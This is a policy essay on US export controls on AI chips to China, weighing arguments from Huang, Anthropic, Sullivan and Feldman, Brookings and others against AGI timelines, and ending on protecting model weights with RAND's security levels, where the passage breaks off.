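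Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme, and it announced the launch on the last day, 21 October (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). Companies then had from April to June 2026 to form consortia and propose packages. Each package had to cover the full stack of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times its internal estimate (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). "This is a race America has to win," he said. Officials also worried that they lacked the staff to carry out the work.

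On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia in what it now called the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Packages that customers choose get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. That makes the programme easier to use, but it weakens the idea that American chips will bring American models and applications with them.

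The long list of sellers shows that American companies want the government's help, but not that foreigners are buying more than they otherwise would. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June that the programme might only approve deals that industry would pursue without it. Salesforce, a software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, illustrates this concern because it says its technology already supported government work in more than 30 countries.

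The largest recent promise of chips came from a separate negotiation. On 23 November the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets security terms for physical access, remote access and the identity of customers.

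The same department had tightened controls the week before. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. (The rule also formally rescinds Biden's diffusion rule.) Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need the licence if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. This should raise the American share of the cloud business, and it keeps more of the chips under American operators. It may also give the Brazilian company a reason to consider buying from Huawei.

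### Huang's case for selling to China

Selling to Qatar is fairly uncontroversial, since Anthropic also supports exports to friendly countries with safeguards. Huang wants to sell to China as well. In October 2025 he told an audience that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, playing devil's advocate, pressed him on this for more than half an hour. Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just declined to release publicly because it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. American companies were getting time to fix them. Patel asked whether it would threaten American security if China had enough compute to build such a model first.

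Huang replied that China already had enough chips. He said its factories could make chips roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which companies had trained most of the models then in use. He added that companies could make up for weaker chips by using twice as many, because China has so much spare electricity. When Patel cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth of America's computing power, Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. His claim is hard to reconcile with the analysis that Anthropic cites, in which Huawei's output in 2026 is 4% of Nvidia's. But a country can have enough chips to train one strong model and still have too few to train many and serve them to the world.

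Huang cares more about which chips developers write software for. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, he said, and they publish more open models than anyone else. Most of them write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they will tune their models for those instead. As the models spread to India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, customers who want something that works without extra setup will buy Huawei's chips to run them. "The day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first, that is a horrible outcome," he told Patel. He compared the controls to policies that he believes drove America's telecoms industry out of most of the world.

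Patel doubted that customers would stay loyal, since Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China, but Chinese companies now dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang answered. He said a driver can change brands from one day to the next, but programmers spend years building on one kind of processor, such as x86, the design behind most personal computers since the 1980s.

Patel also pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang said that this took a lot of work. That is probably true, but Patel had noted earlier in the interview that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five giant cloud companies, which can afford the work. Small customers can't, so the hospital in Jakarta is much more likely to stay with the chips it already uses. Alibaba and ByteDance are more like the cloud giants than like the hospital,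 so Huang's point about habit is a better reason to sell in Indonesia than in China.

Patel and Huang came closest to engaging with each other's arguments when Patel accused Huang of contradicting himself. Huang seemed to be saying both that Chinese companies would manage well without Nvidia and that they wanted its chips because the chips were better. Huang saw no conflict, since people without a better choice use what they have. Both can be true if Huawei's chips are adequate but harder to use. But Patel's argument was that any extra compute would help a Chinese company train a better model or run more copies of it, even if China already had some. Huang didn't deny that. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He thought the benefit to America's position in chips mattered more.

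That benefit is partly revenue, but the revenue argument is weak for now. Huang told Patel that demand for AI computing exceeded supply. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes doesn't need Chinese sales to fund its next design. Huawei may also be able to sell everything it makes, which would weaken Krishnan's point about its revenue. Revenue should matter more to both companies once factories catch up with demand, and Huang expects any bottleneck to last two or three years at most. The revenue argument therefore depends on beliefs about timelines, since it matters most to people who think the contest will still be open after that.

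Huang doesn't propose to sell China everything. He told Patel that nobody was advocating "all or nothing" and put American buyers first, as he did later in his Senate testimony. Lisa Su had made a narrower case at the Axios summit. She accepted controls on the best chips and never claimed that China had to be among the customers. Neither has offered a rule for which chips China should be allowed to buy. If China could always buy the generation behind the newest, it would get access to better chips each time Nvidia launched a new generation.

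### "Buy it until you can make it"

Chhabra, of Anthropic, rejects the idea that China will stay a customer. He described its industrial strategy to ChinaTalk as "buy it until you can make it" and challenged anyone to name a sector in which keeping China "addicted" to American technology had worked. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that Google and Anthropic had both learned to train models without CUDA for purely commercial reasons. Chhabra thought a committed state could probably do the same.

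The best reply is that exports only have to slow China's development of its own chips, not stop it. Chhabra himself accepts that denying China chips also only buys time. Huawei improves when it has demanding customers and programmers who find faults in its products and write tools to get round them. It gets less of this help in a year when ByteDance can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. Beijing has acted as though it agrees. It told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and its customs officers then held up the H200s. Beijing would have had little reason to turn away the better product if it expected American chips to do its own industry no harm, though it may also have feared hidden tracking or dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

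But if Beijing can turn the chips away, it also controls how much the exports benefit the United States. It can admit enough chips for the companies that most need them to train strong models, and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Several big internet companies obtained batches of about 10,000 H200s in 2026, which is consistent with that strategy. China would then get useful compute, and few of its programmers would stay with Nvidia. The reply to Chhabra is much stronger for India or Brazil, where the government isn't reserving the market for a national champion.

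### What the scholars argue

The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, because those effects depend on people and institutions that change slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around the motors.

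Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion begins when people use the editor, and goes further when organisations change how they work because of it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test results don't show whether a product is useful. Sacks's remarks about applications and human checking are similar.

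Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend selling chips to China, however. They treat export controls as a form of nonproliferation, which covers any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt that nonproliferation can work for long, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call it "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences across society, so that an attacker with a capable model finds fewer weaknesses to exploit. Their argument is a reason not to rely on withholding chips for safety, but it doesn't support the claim that exports make a country stronger.

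They also worry about races, but mainly about companies or governments that rush products into use without adequate oversight. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission for the dispute over China, because Amodei says he most wants to prevent military dominance, and an official can't cite their essay to answer him on that point.

Their view is also a reason not to measure power by chips. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, wrote that they see diffusion as slow, messy social change that "you can't just speed along by purchasing more chips from Nvidia".

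Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, for the claim that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread a new technology, and that this affects their power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies three industrial revolutions and argues that the countries that rose had spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or machine tools, through their whole economy. He attributes their success in spreading it to having trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. He rejects the theory that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

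Ding's cases are a problem for both definitions of winning. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemistry and sold most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook it as an industrial power by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies won much of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, but Japan didn't overtake the United States. Germany and Japan had the kind of export success that Krishnan wants to measure. If Ding is right, Washington should worry less about Nvidia's share of foreign markets and more about whether ordinary American companies can find people who know how to use AI. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* recommends such a policy, a "diffusion-centric" one aimed at long-term productivity growth.

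The people who best fit the normal-technology label don't define winning as market share. Sacks shares their doubts about a sudden takeoff, but he kept the idea of a national race. He also claimed only to describe the situation in August 2025 and did not say that change would take decades.

Huang often talks like someone with the normal-technology view. He told Patel that applications were the most important layer of AI because that layer "diffuses into society", and he rejected any comparison with nuclear weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang speaks as if he ran an ordinary computer hardware business. But Huang's case for exports doesn't seem to depend on the normal-technology view. When Patel suggested that the next few years might be the critical ones, Huang didn't dispute the timing. He said that in that case the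 United States had to make sure all the world's models were built on American technology during those years.

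## Does expecting AGI soon logically require chip denial?

Huang could accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the next few years are the critical ones and still want to sell chips to China. He may be wrong about what the sales would achieve, but he wasn't contradicting himself. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether more chips would help China build it, whether it matters who builds it first, and what harm withholding the chips would do.

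Even so, people often infer a chip policy directly from when they expect AGI, whether they expect it soon or late. In March 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics set out both lines of reasoning in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* without taking a side. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, export controls limit how much advanced AI China can run just when it matters most. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost Nvidia revenue and sped up that industry's development.

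Dylan Patel, a chip analyst at SemiAnalysis, was blunter in Fridman's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, a podcast from February 2025. If the economy keeps changing at the pace of the past 20 years, he said, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". He thought the answer depended on whether AI would change society within a cutoff of somewhere between five and ten years. Since he expected the change sooner than that, he thought limiting China's compute was the only way to gain a sizeable advantage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert said on the same podcast that if Washington gets the timing wrong, China would invest heavily in chip factories, end up with more capacity than everyone else and sell subsidised chips to the world, while Nvidia and TSMC would lose the sales that fund their next products.

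### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman separated the beliefs that this reasoning runs together. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in the journal Foreign Affairs in January. Sullivan had been President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman, a law student at Yale, had built AI systems for the government. They think every confident argument about AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about the future, and they try to expose those assumptions with three questions:

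- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or plateau for an extended period? They assume that superintelligence could improve itself. They call the alternative "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It has impressive scientific, economic and military uses, but it hits limits, at least for a while, and does some tasks much better than others.
- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy? A rival might steal model weights, distil a better model, or find clever ways to train on older hardware. Catching up is hard if the best AI also depends on things that a rival can't easily copy, such as huge numbers of good chips, unusual data and experienced staff.
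- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate American breakthroughs later?

Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds. The table gives what Sullivan and Feldman advise in each.

| World | Chips | Weights and security | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Tighten controls to the limits of enforceability, at every layer of the supply chain | Harden weights, training data and data centres against theft and sabotage | No specific advice |
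| 2. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | Protect American compute | Protect weights and key staff; keep China from buying the intellectual property of failed companies | Give allies secure access, but prevent uncontrolled spread |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Controls may buy time, but are useless if China has adequate chips of its own | Prepare cyber, biological and other defences, since rivals will copy breakthroughs | Work with allies and China to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states |
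| 4. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | No specific advice, though Washington could try to block others from the frontier | Use the short lead to strengthen defences | Spread American systems abroad before China does |
| 5. No superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering sales elsewhere | Keep protecting models and data centres | Push adoption hard, at home and abroad |
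| 6. No superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | No specific advice | Keep critical elements at home | Offer partners access, putting safety ahead of speed |
| 7. No superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Controls help less and could even do harm | Secrecy gains little; consider releasing safe versions of key systems | Make it a core part of foreign policy, with public finance |
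| 8. No superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | No specific advice | Expect open models to dominate | Make American and allied systems the global default |

World 1 is close to the one Amodei describes, and Sullivan and Feldman would restrict chips there at least as tightly as he would. They would consider a new Manhattan Project. They would also seek an agreement with Beijing to limit development while safety work catches up, though they expect such a deal to be fragile.

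If the prospect of superintelligence were what justified chip controls, the controls would be worth having in the first four worlds and not in the last four. Sullivan and Feldman don't find that. In World 5 there is no superintelligence, but they still value controls because they slow China down in a long contest over innovation. In World 3 superintelligence is achievable, but the controls become "essentially useless" if China has a workable alternative to American chips. (If China is catching up by theft or distillation instead, they think controls can still buy some time.)

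Sullivan and Feldman's advice on chips depends more on how easy it is to catch up than on whether AI leads to superintelligence. With or without superintelligence, they would keep the controls if catching up is hard and China is racing, and they doubt the value of controls if catching up is easy. They acknowledge that an official can't simply observe how easy catching up is and then choose a policy, because export controls are one of the things that make it hard.

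None of the three questions is about a date. The closest they come is a plateau that lasts for "an extended period" of unstated length, so superintelligence could arrive in 2028 or 2045 in the same world. The AGI timeline is still one influence on the answer to one of the questions, because China will probably have much better chips of its own by 2045, which should make catching up easier.

The answer also depends on whether China is racing to AGI. Sullivan and Feldman give explicit advice about export controls only for the four worlds in which it is, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying the H200, although the chip is better than any they can get at home. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that a country in an all-out race to AGI would not refuse the better chip. This is decent evidence against an all-out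 race, but a government that expects a longer race might also turn down good chips today to secure its own supply later. Selling chips to China would not be safe even if it isn't racing now. Sullivan and Feldman think it would probably start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and it could then use whatever chips it had already bought.

The framework doesn't establish which world we are in, so it can't settle whether to sell H200s. Sullivan had called the decision to sell them "nuts" the month before. To reach that view from the framework, he must also believe that a world in which controls work is likely, or that it is dangerous enough to prepare for even if it is unlikely.

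### If superintelligence isn't near, should the controls go?

A February commentary from the Brookings Institution, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen...* (2026), used the same framework to defend the sales. It argued that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was imminent and required chips that only the United States had, because delaying China by a few years would then have given American companies a permanent lead. But it argued that progress had plateaued. Larger models were bringing only modest gains, and the leading models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use. The strictest controls had therefore lost their justification, but they still shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and left it to Chinese companies.

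The plateau claim looks doubtful, because METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before. Even if the claim were true, would it follow that the controls should be looser?

Even if imminent superintelligence would be a good reason for chip controls, losing that reason would not by itself make them unjustified, since there could be others. Brookings avoids the mistake of assuming otherwise because it also lists the controls' downsides. Its argument depends on whether imminent superintelligence was the only reason strong enough to outweigh those downsides.

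Chris McGuire, who worked on chips and AI at Biden's National Security Council for almost three years before joining CFR, says the chip controls never depended on an intelligence explosion. In 2026 he told Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague and the host of *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that officials disagreed in 2022 about whether the scaling laws would hold. Some were certain they would, and McGuire thought it a strong possibility, but he said all of them saw the return on the controls as "very positive, no matter what". He said the aim was to keep as large a lead over China as possible, whether or not anyone reached AGI. He expected powerful AI to help with military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks.

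McGuire helped run the policy he is defending and is recalling it years later, but his reasons don't depend on his memory. Better AI would be useful to an army even if it never improved itself.

A lead in compute might also grow without any takeoff. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how a country with more chips could build better AI products, earn more revenue from them, and spend that revenue on more research. Huang makes the same argument about chipmakers when he defends exports. But if reinvested profits make Nvidia stronger, they should make Alibaba stronger too, so anyone who accepts the argument has to decide which company gains more from a chip sale.

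Brookings also treats two of Sullivan and Feldman's questions as one. It assumes that rivals can't quickly imitate superintelligence, but Worlds 3 and 4 have both superintelligence and easy imitation. Some of its best evidence concerns imitation. It notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, an open model with coding abilities similar to Claude's, entirely on Chinese chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba made popular models despite the controls. If those examples are representative, catching up is easy, and Sullivan and Feldman would agree that controls do less good, even if superintelligence were imminent. If progress had plateaued but catching up stayed hard, they would keep the controls. So the Brookings conclusion depends more on the success of Chinese chips, and less on the plateau, than the title suggests.

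### Could chip policy come too late?

A short timeline can also be a reason to give up on chip policy, as David Manheim argued in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. If AI takes off before about 2028, he wrote, the location of the chips is already settled, because new chip factories and power stations take most of a decade to make a difference. If AI develops gradually, in his view, it will spread everywhere long before slightly faster growth gives any country a decisive advantage, and the countries that use AI best will win, wherever the chips come from.

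Manheim also doubted that governments could keep chips out of China for long. He compared chips to Russian oil, which Russia still sells despite sanctions, and thought a ban works like a large tax. A commenter who works on export policy replied that even leaky sanctions had forced Russia to sell its oil at $15 to $20 a barrel below the usual price. He argued that the controls don't need to stop every chip, because if the United States kept ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries had equally good models.

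Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, answered the claim that it was too late more directly. He separated chips from the machines that make them, because controls on the two take effect at very different speeds. A Chinese company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them, though it can run existing models on them sooner. He therefore expected a change in chip controls to affect Chinese AI within one to two years. New controls on chipmaking machines would begin to limit production in the late 2020s and affect AI models a year or two later, around 2030.

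Manheim accepted this and added a note to his post saying that chip export controls probably would matter, though he still doubted that policies on chip production would. He kept part of his objection, pointing out that some of the forecasters Grunewald had mentioned expected AI to match the best human programmers by about 2029. If they were right, controls that start to affect models in 2030 would come too late.

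Manheim conceded more on renting. He had assumed that it hardly matters who owns the chips, since Chinese companies can pay to use chips and models elsewhere. Grunewald replied that AI developers dislike depending on rented chips, partly because of cost and uncertainty, and that Washington could cut off large customers whenever it wanted. In a conflict, a government can also seize data centres on its own territory. Manheim said he had "updated substantially". Since then the BIS has moved to restrict remote access, as Grunewald thought it could.

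Grunewald's delays imply that a chip that reached a Chinese data centre's supplier in December 2026 would start to affect Chinese models roughly between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Someone who is sure AGI will arrive in mid-2027 should therefore expect new chip sales to have little influence on who trains it first. The sales could still matter afterwards, because China could use the chips to run its own AGI.

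#### Do controls work better early or late?

The usual reasoning depends on controls working best in the short run, before China learns to make its own chips. Barath Harithas argued nearly the reverse in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. He estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. But he didn't think these totals were decisive, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American models. When he wrote, the largest American training runs used around 100,000 chips. He thought China could already assemble that many from smuggled chips, weaker chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and its own production, and that it might keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000.

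If the trend continues, a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, and Harithas expects China's improvised supply to fall short. On his account, someone who expects AGI in 2032 has more reason to support chip denial than someone who expects it in 2027, who has reason to doubt that denial will stop China from building it.

McGuire also says that the controls hurt China more over time. He told Mallaby that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's, and that by Huawei's own plans it would be 17 times as good in two years. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

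Dylan Patel and Harithas both expect China to make more chips. They differ over whether its production will grow faster than the number of chips a frontier model needs. If the need grows faster, controls become more effective for some years and start to weaken only when Chinese factories catch up. That could happen in 2032 or 2045, and the year matters as much to the argument as the date of AGI.

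Harithas may be too pessimistic about the near term, because training a model is only the first step. Dylan Patel, quoted by ICLE, argued that "training a model does effectively nothing". The economic and military gains come from running the model, which takes far more compute. China might get enough chips to train an AGI in 2027 and still run far fewer copies than the United States. Chip sales could greatly increase the number China could run. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from the chips made in 2026. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, depending largely on how many China wanted to buy.

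Actual sales have been heavily restricted. The Carnegie Endowment noted that selling China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips is very different from selling it several million. A person can support the smaller sale and oppose the larger one without changing their mind about AGI.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these beliefs combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

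Suppose that withholding chips from China helps the United States only if AGI arrives in the window between when newly sold chips would start to affect Chinese AI and when China has good enough chips of its own. If AGI comes earlier, the chips arrive too late to matter, and if it comes later, China doesn't need them. Let P be the chance that AGI arrives inside this window.

Now suppose that the difference between winning and losing is worth 100 points, and that denying chips within the window raises the American chance of winning by 0.1, say from 0.6 to 0.7. Denial also costs 2 points whatever happens, in lost sales and in help to Huawei. The expected gain from denial is then

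P × 0.1 × 100 = 10P.

Denial is worthwhile if 10P is greater than 2, so the threshold is P = 0.2. Four people might apply this as follows:

| Belief | P | Expected gain from denial | Cost of denial | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in a few years | 0.6 | 6 | 2 | Deny |
| AGI in several decades | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Sell |
| AGI within months | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Sell |
| AGI in several decades, and denial is cheap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Deny |

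The first two people behave as the hypothesis predicts. The person who expects AGI within months has the shortest timeline but favours sales, like the sceptic, because both think AGI will probably arrive outside the window. Support for denial is therefore highest among people who expect AGI at some middle date. In this example, "AGI soon" has to mean soon enough that China can't yet make its own chips, but late enough that the chips it buys now would matter.

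The last person shares the sceptic's view of AGI and differs only in thinking that denial has a low cost. They might think this because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers, or because Beijing will replace American chips whatever Washington does. At a cost of 0.5, the threshold falls to P = 0.05.

The 0.1 matters at least as much as P. If Harithas is right that China can gather enough chips for one leading company despite denial, denial might improve the American chance by only 0.02. Even at P = 0.6, the expected gain would be 1.2, less than the cost of 2, so someone confident that AGI will arrive in a few years should favour sales. Huang's claim that China already has enough chips would, if true, have the same effect.

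The example also leaves out any benefit that denial has without AGI, such as slowing China's army. One can subtract that benefit from the cost. McGuire seems to think the benefit is larger than the cost. If it is, the net cost is negative and denial is right even when P is zero, so someone can support strict controls without any opinion about AGI.

### Which premises are missing?

To get from "AGI is coming soon" to "deny China chips", a person needs to believe roughly the following:

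1. AGI will probably arrive after newly sold chips take effect and before China can replace them.
2. The chips would make a real difference to China, which couldn't get enough compute by smuggling, renting or making its own.
3. Whoever gets there first, or runs far more copies, gains a large advantage that lasts.
4. The United States is better off trying to get there first than trying to stop or slow the race by agreement.
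5. The expected gain is larger than everything denial costs.

The conclusion follows from these premises. Amodei accepts something close to all of them, since he wants companies to slow down but would keep the chip controls while negotiating with China. Huang rejects at least the second and the fifth.

The fourth premise divides people who expect AGI soon. Manheim thinks that in the fastest scenarios, international cooperation to keep AI under control is probably the most important task. Fights over hardware could then do more harm than good. Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022, now has a similar worry, though he doesn't expect a sudden takeoff. He told McGuire that Washington had to prioritize either the threat from China or the danger of terrorists and rogue states getting powerful AI. It could recruit China to help with the second, but China would be unlikely to help if Washington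 denied it chips.

McGuire answered that the Biden administration had considered this and thought Beijing would not cooperate in good faith, because it sees arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He also thought rivals could cooperate on narrow problems while they compete. During the Cold War, American officials quietly worked with the Soviets on locks that stop anyone from arming a stolen nuclear weapon. That example supports his point about narrow safety measures, which did not weaken either side, but it is less relevant to an agreement to slow AI down, which could put one side at a serious disadvantage.

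Besides Nvidia's revenue, the fifth premise covers the risk of a war in Taiwan, which ICLE raises. TSMC makes most of the world's best chips there, and a war would probably stop production, so China has a reason not to start one as long as it depends on those chips. If Washington cuts China off, China has less to lose. This risk exists regardless of when AGI arrives. Nobody can reliably quantify it, but even a small increase in the chance of war could outweigh all the lost sales.

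A long timeline doesn't by itself justify selling chips to China either. The argument for sales also assumes that no benefit short of AGI justifies the controls, and that sales would slow Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing can prevent by keeping the chips out. Nor does a long timeline rule out other kinds of control. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would allow the sale of finished chips and tighten controls on the machines that make them. This fits a long timeline fairly well, because China would have less reason to build its own industry if it could buy good chips, and would find it harder to do so without the equipment. Someone with a short timeline should care more about the chips, since new limits on machines would probably take about five years to affect Chinese models, judging by Grunewald's figures.

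### Policy for people who aren't sure

Few officials can be confident about all five premises. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials start from the world they think most likely, then ask how each policy would turn out in the others, particularly the most dangerous. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. They also want the intelligence agencies to watch for signs that the world is changing, such as faster progress at the frontier or heavier Chinese investment. ICLE likewise asks for controls flexible enough to adjust as the evidence changes.

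The usual case for denial under uncertainty is that one mistake would be much worse than the other. If Washington withholds chips and AGI takes decades, some American companies lose money and Huawei grows faster. If it sells them and AGI arrives soon, it may have helped its main rival win the AI race, a far greater loss. This argument is reasonable, but large enough stakes can justify any policy against even a small risk, so it still needs some estimate of how much denial would change the odds. It can also understate the harm of withholding chips. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, which concerns controls on AI models, calls the consequences of controlling too much "equally dire" but harder to explain. And if Dylan Patel is right about the long run, the United States could lose its lead in chips altogether by withholding them.

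Denial is easier to reverse than selling, which counts in its favour. If Washington withholds chips now, it can still start selling them next year, but it can't take back the chips it sells this year. McGuire made this point against selling until AI looks dangerous and then stopping, because China would keep using the chips it had bought and the cutoff would take a few years to have its full effect. But denial can't be completely reversed either. Chinese factories that open during it won't close when it ends, and programmers who have learned to use Huawei's chips may stay with them.

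Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them, since an American cloud company can cut off a customer's access. McGuire saw some merit in this argument, but Mallaby asked how anyone would know which customers to cut off when Chinese companies can use front accounts.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would let China buy a limited number of chips that match the best China can already make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving China each advance in American chip design. This rule would have blocked the H200, since Chinese companies can't get anything as good at home. The limit on numbers would matter just as much, because Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so a large supply of equally good American chips would still add a lot to China's compute.

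## Why does protecting model weights matter more to those who expect AGI soon?

A Chinese company that can't get enough chips to train a leading model could instead steal one by copying its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Amodei expects powerful AI to cost at least tens of billions of dollars, so a thief could save far more in future.

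The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards and monitoring, but still needs chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of answering a few questions at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but running millions of copies around the clock takes enormous data centres, so export controls make stolen weights less useful to China. The controls may also make theft more tempting, because a company that can't train its own model has more to gain from stealing one.

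### What a stolen model is worth

Suppose a Chinese company steals the best American model, and would otherwise have needed a year to build or download one as good. If the model is a useful product but doesn't speed up research, the company gets a year's use out of it. After that the copy is worth very little, because the company would have had an equally good model by then anyway.

In June 2026, Sebastian Mallaby's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, put China about eight months behind the American frontier. Mallaby expected China to match Claude Mythos Preview soon and, if it kept to its current practice, to release the resulting model with open weights. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, guarding the original's weights protects little. The months before that still matter to Mallaby because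 he fears what criminals would do with such a model, but he doesn't think a country wins the race by reaching the frontier first.

Now suppose the model can do AI research, and doubles the pace of research at any company that has it. In twelve months, the thief makes twenty-four months of progress. The stolen model is out of date by then, but the thief keeps the extra year of progress.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It shows each company's own research in the year after the theft, measured in months of progress at the old pace. The numbers are based on the assumption that the Chinese company's own models don't speed up its research.

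| Does AI speed up research? | Theft? | American progress | Chinese progress | Change in American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12 | 12 | None |
| No | Yes | 12 | 12 | None |
| It doubles the pace | No | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| It doubles the pace | Yes | 24 | 24 | None |
| It doubles the pace | Yes, but the thief has the chips for only half the speed-up | 24 | 18 | +6 |

If AI speeds up research, a single theft of model weights can erase the growing lead that the frontier definition of winning depends on. The last row shows why people who worry about theft also tend to want chip controls.

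Stealing the best American model adds little if a Chinese model eight months behind speeds up research nearly as much. A thief also might not get the full benefit, because the American company's pace depends on its staff, tools and data as well as its model.

Strong security takes years to build. RAND thought the measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years, so people who expect AGI in 2028 think the work is already late. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2045 should want the weights guarded just as closely in 2045, but can wait to see how AI develops. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls, mainly for buildings, hardware and staff. It aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late for Amodei's timeline.

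*The Checklist*, an essay on what AI companies must do to stay safe, predicts that the weights of transformative AI will be among the world's most sought-after resources. One reader replied that if timelines are short, nothing matters more at the margin than having extreme security in place by the time AI substantially accelerates research.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways someone might get at a model's weights, in nine categories that cover software, suppliers, buildings and staff, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because an attacker needs only one route that works.

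RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice throughout the company; weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of defence |
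| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage and specialised hardware; four layers |
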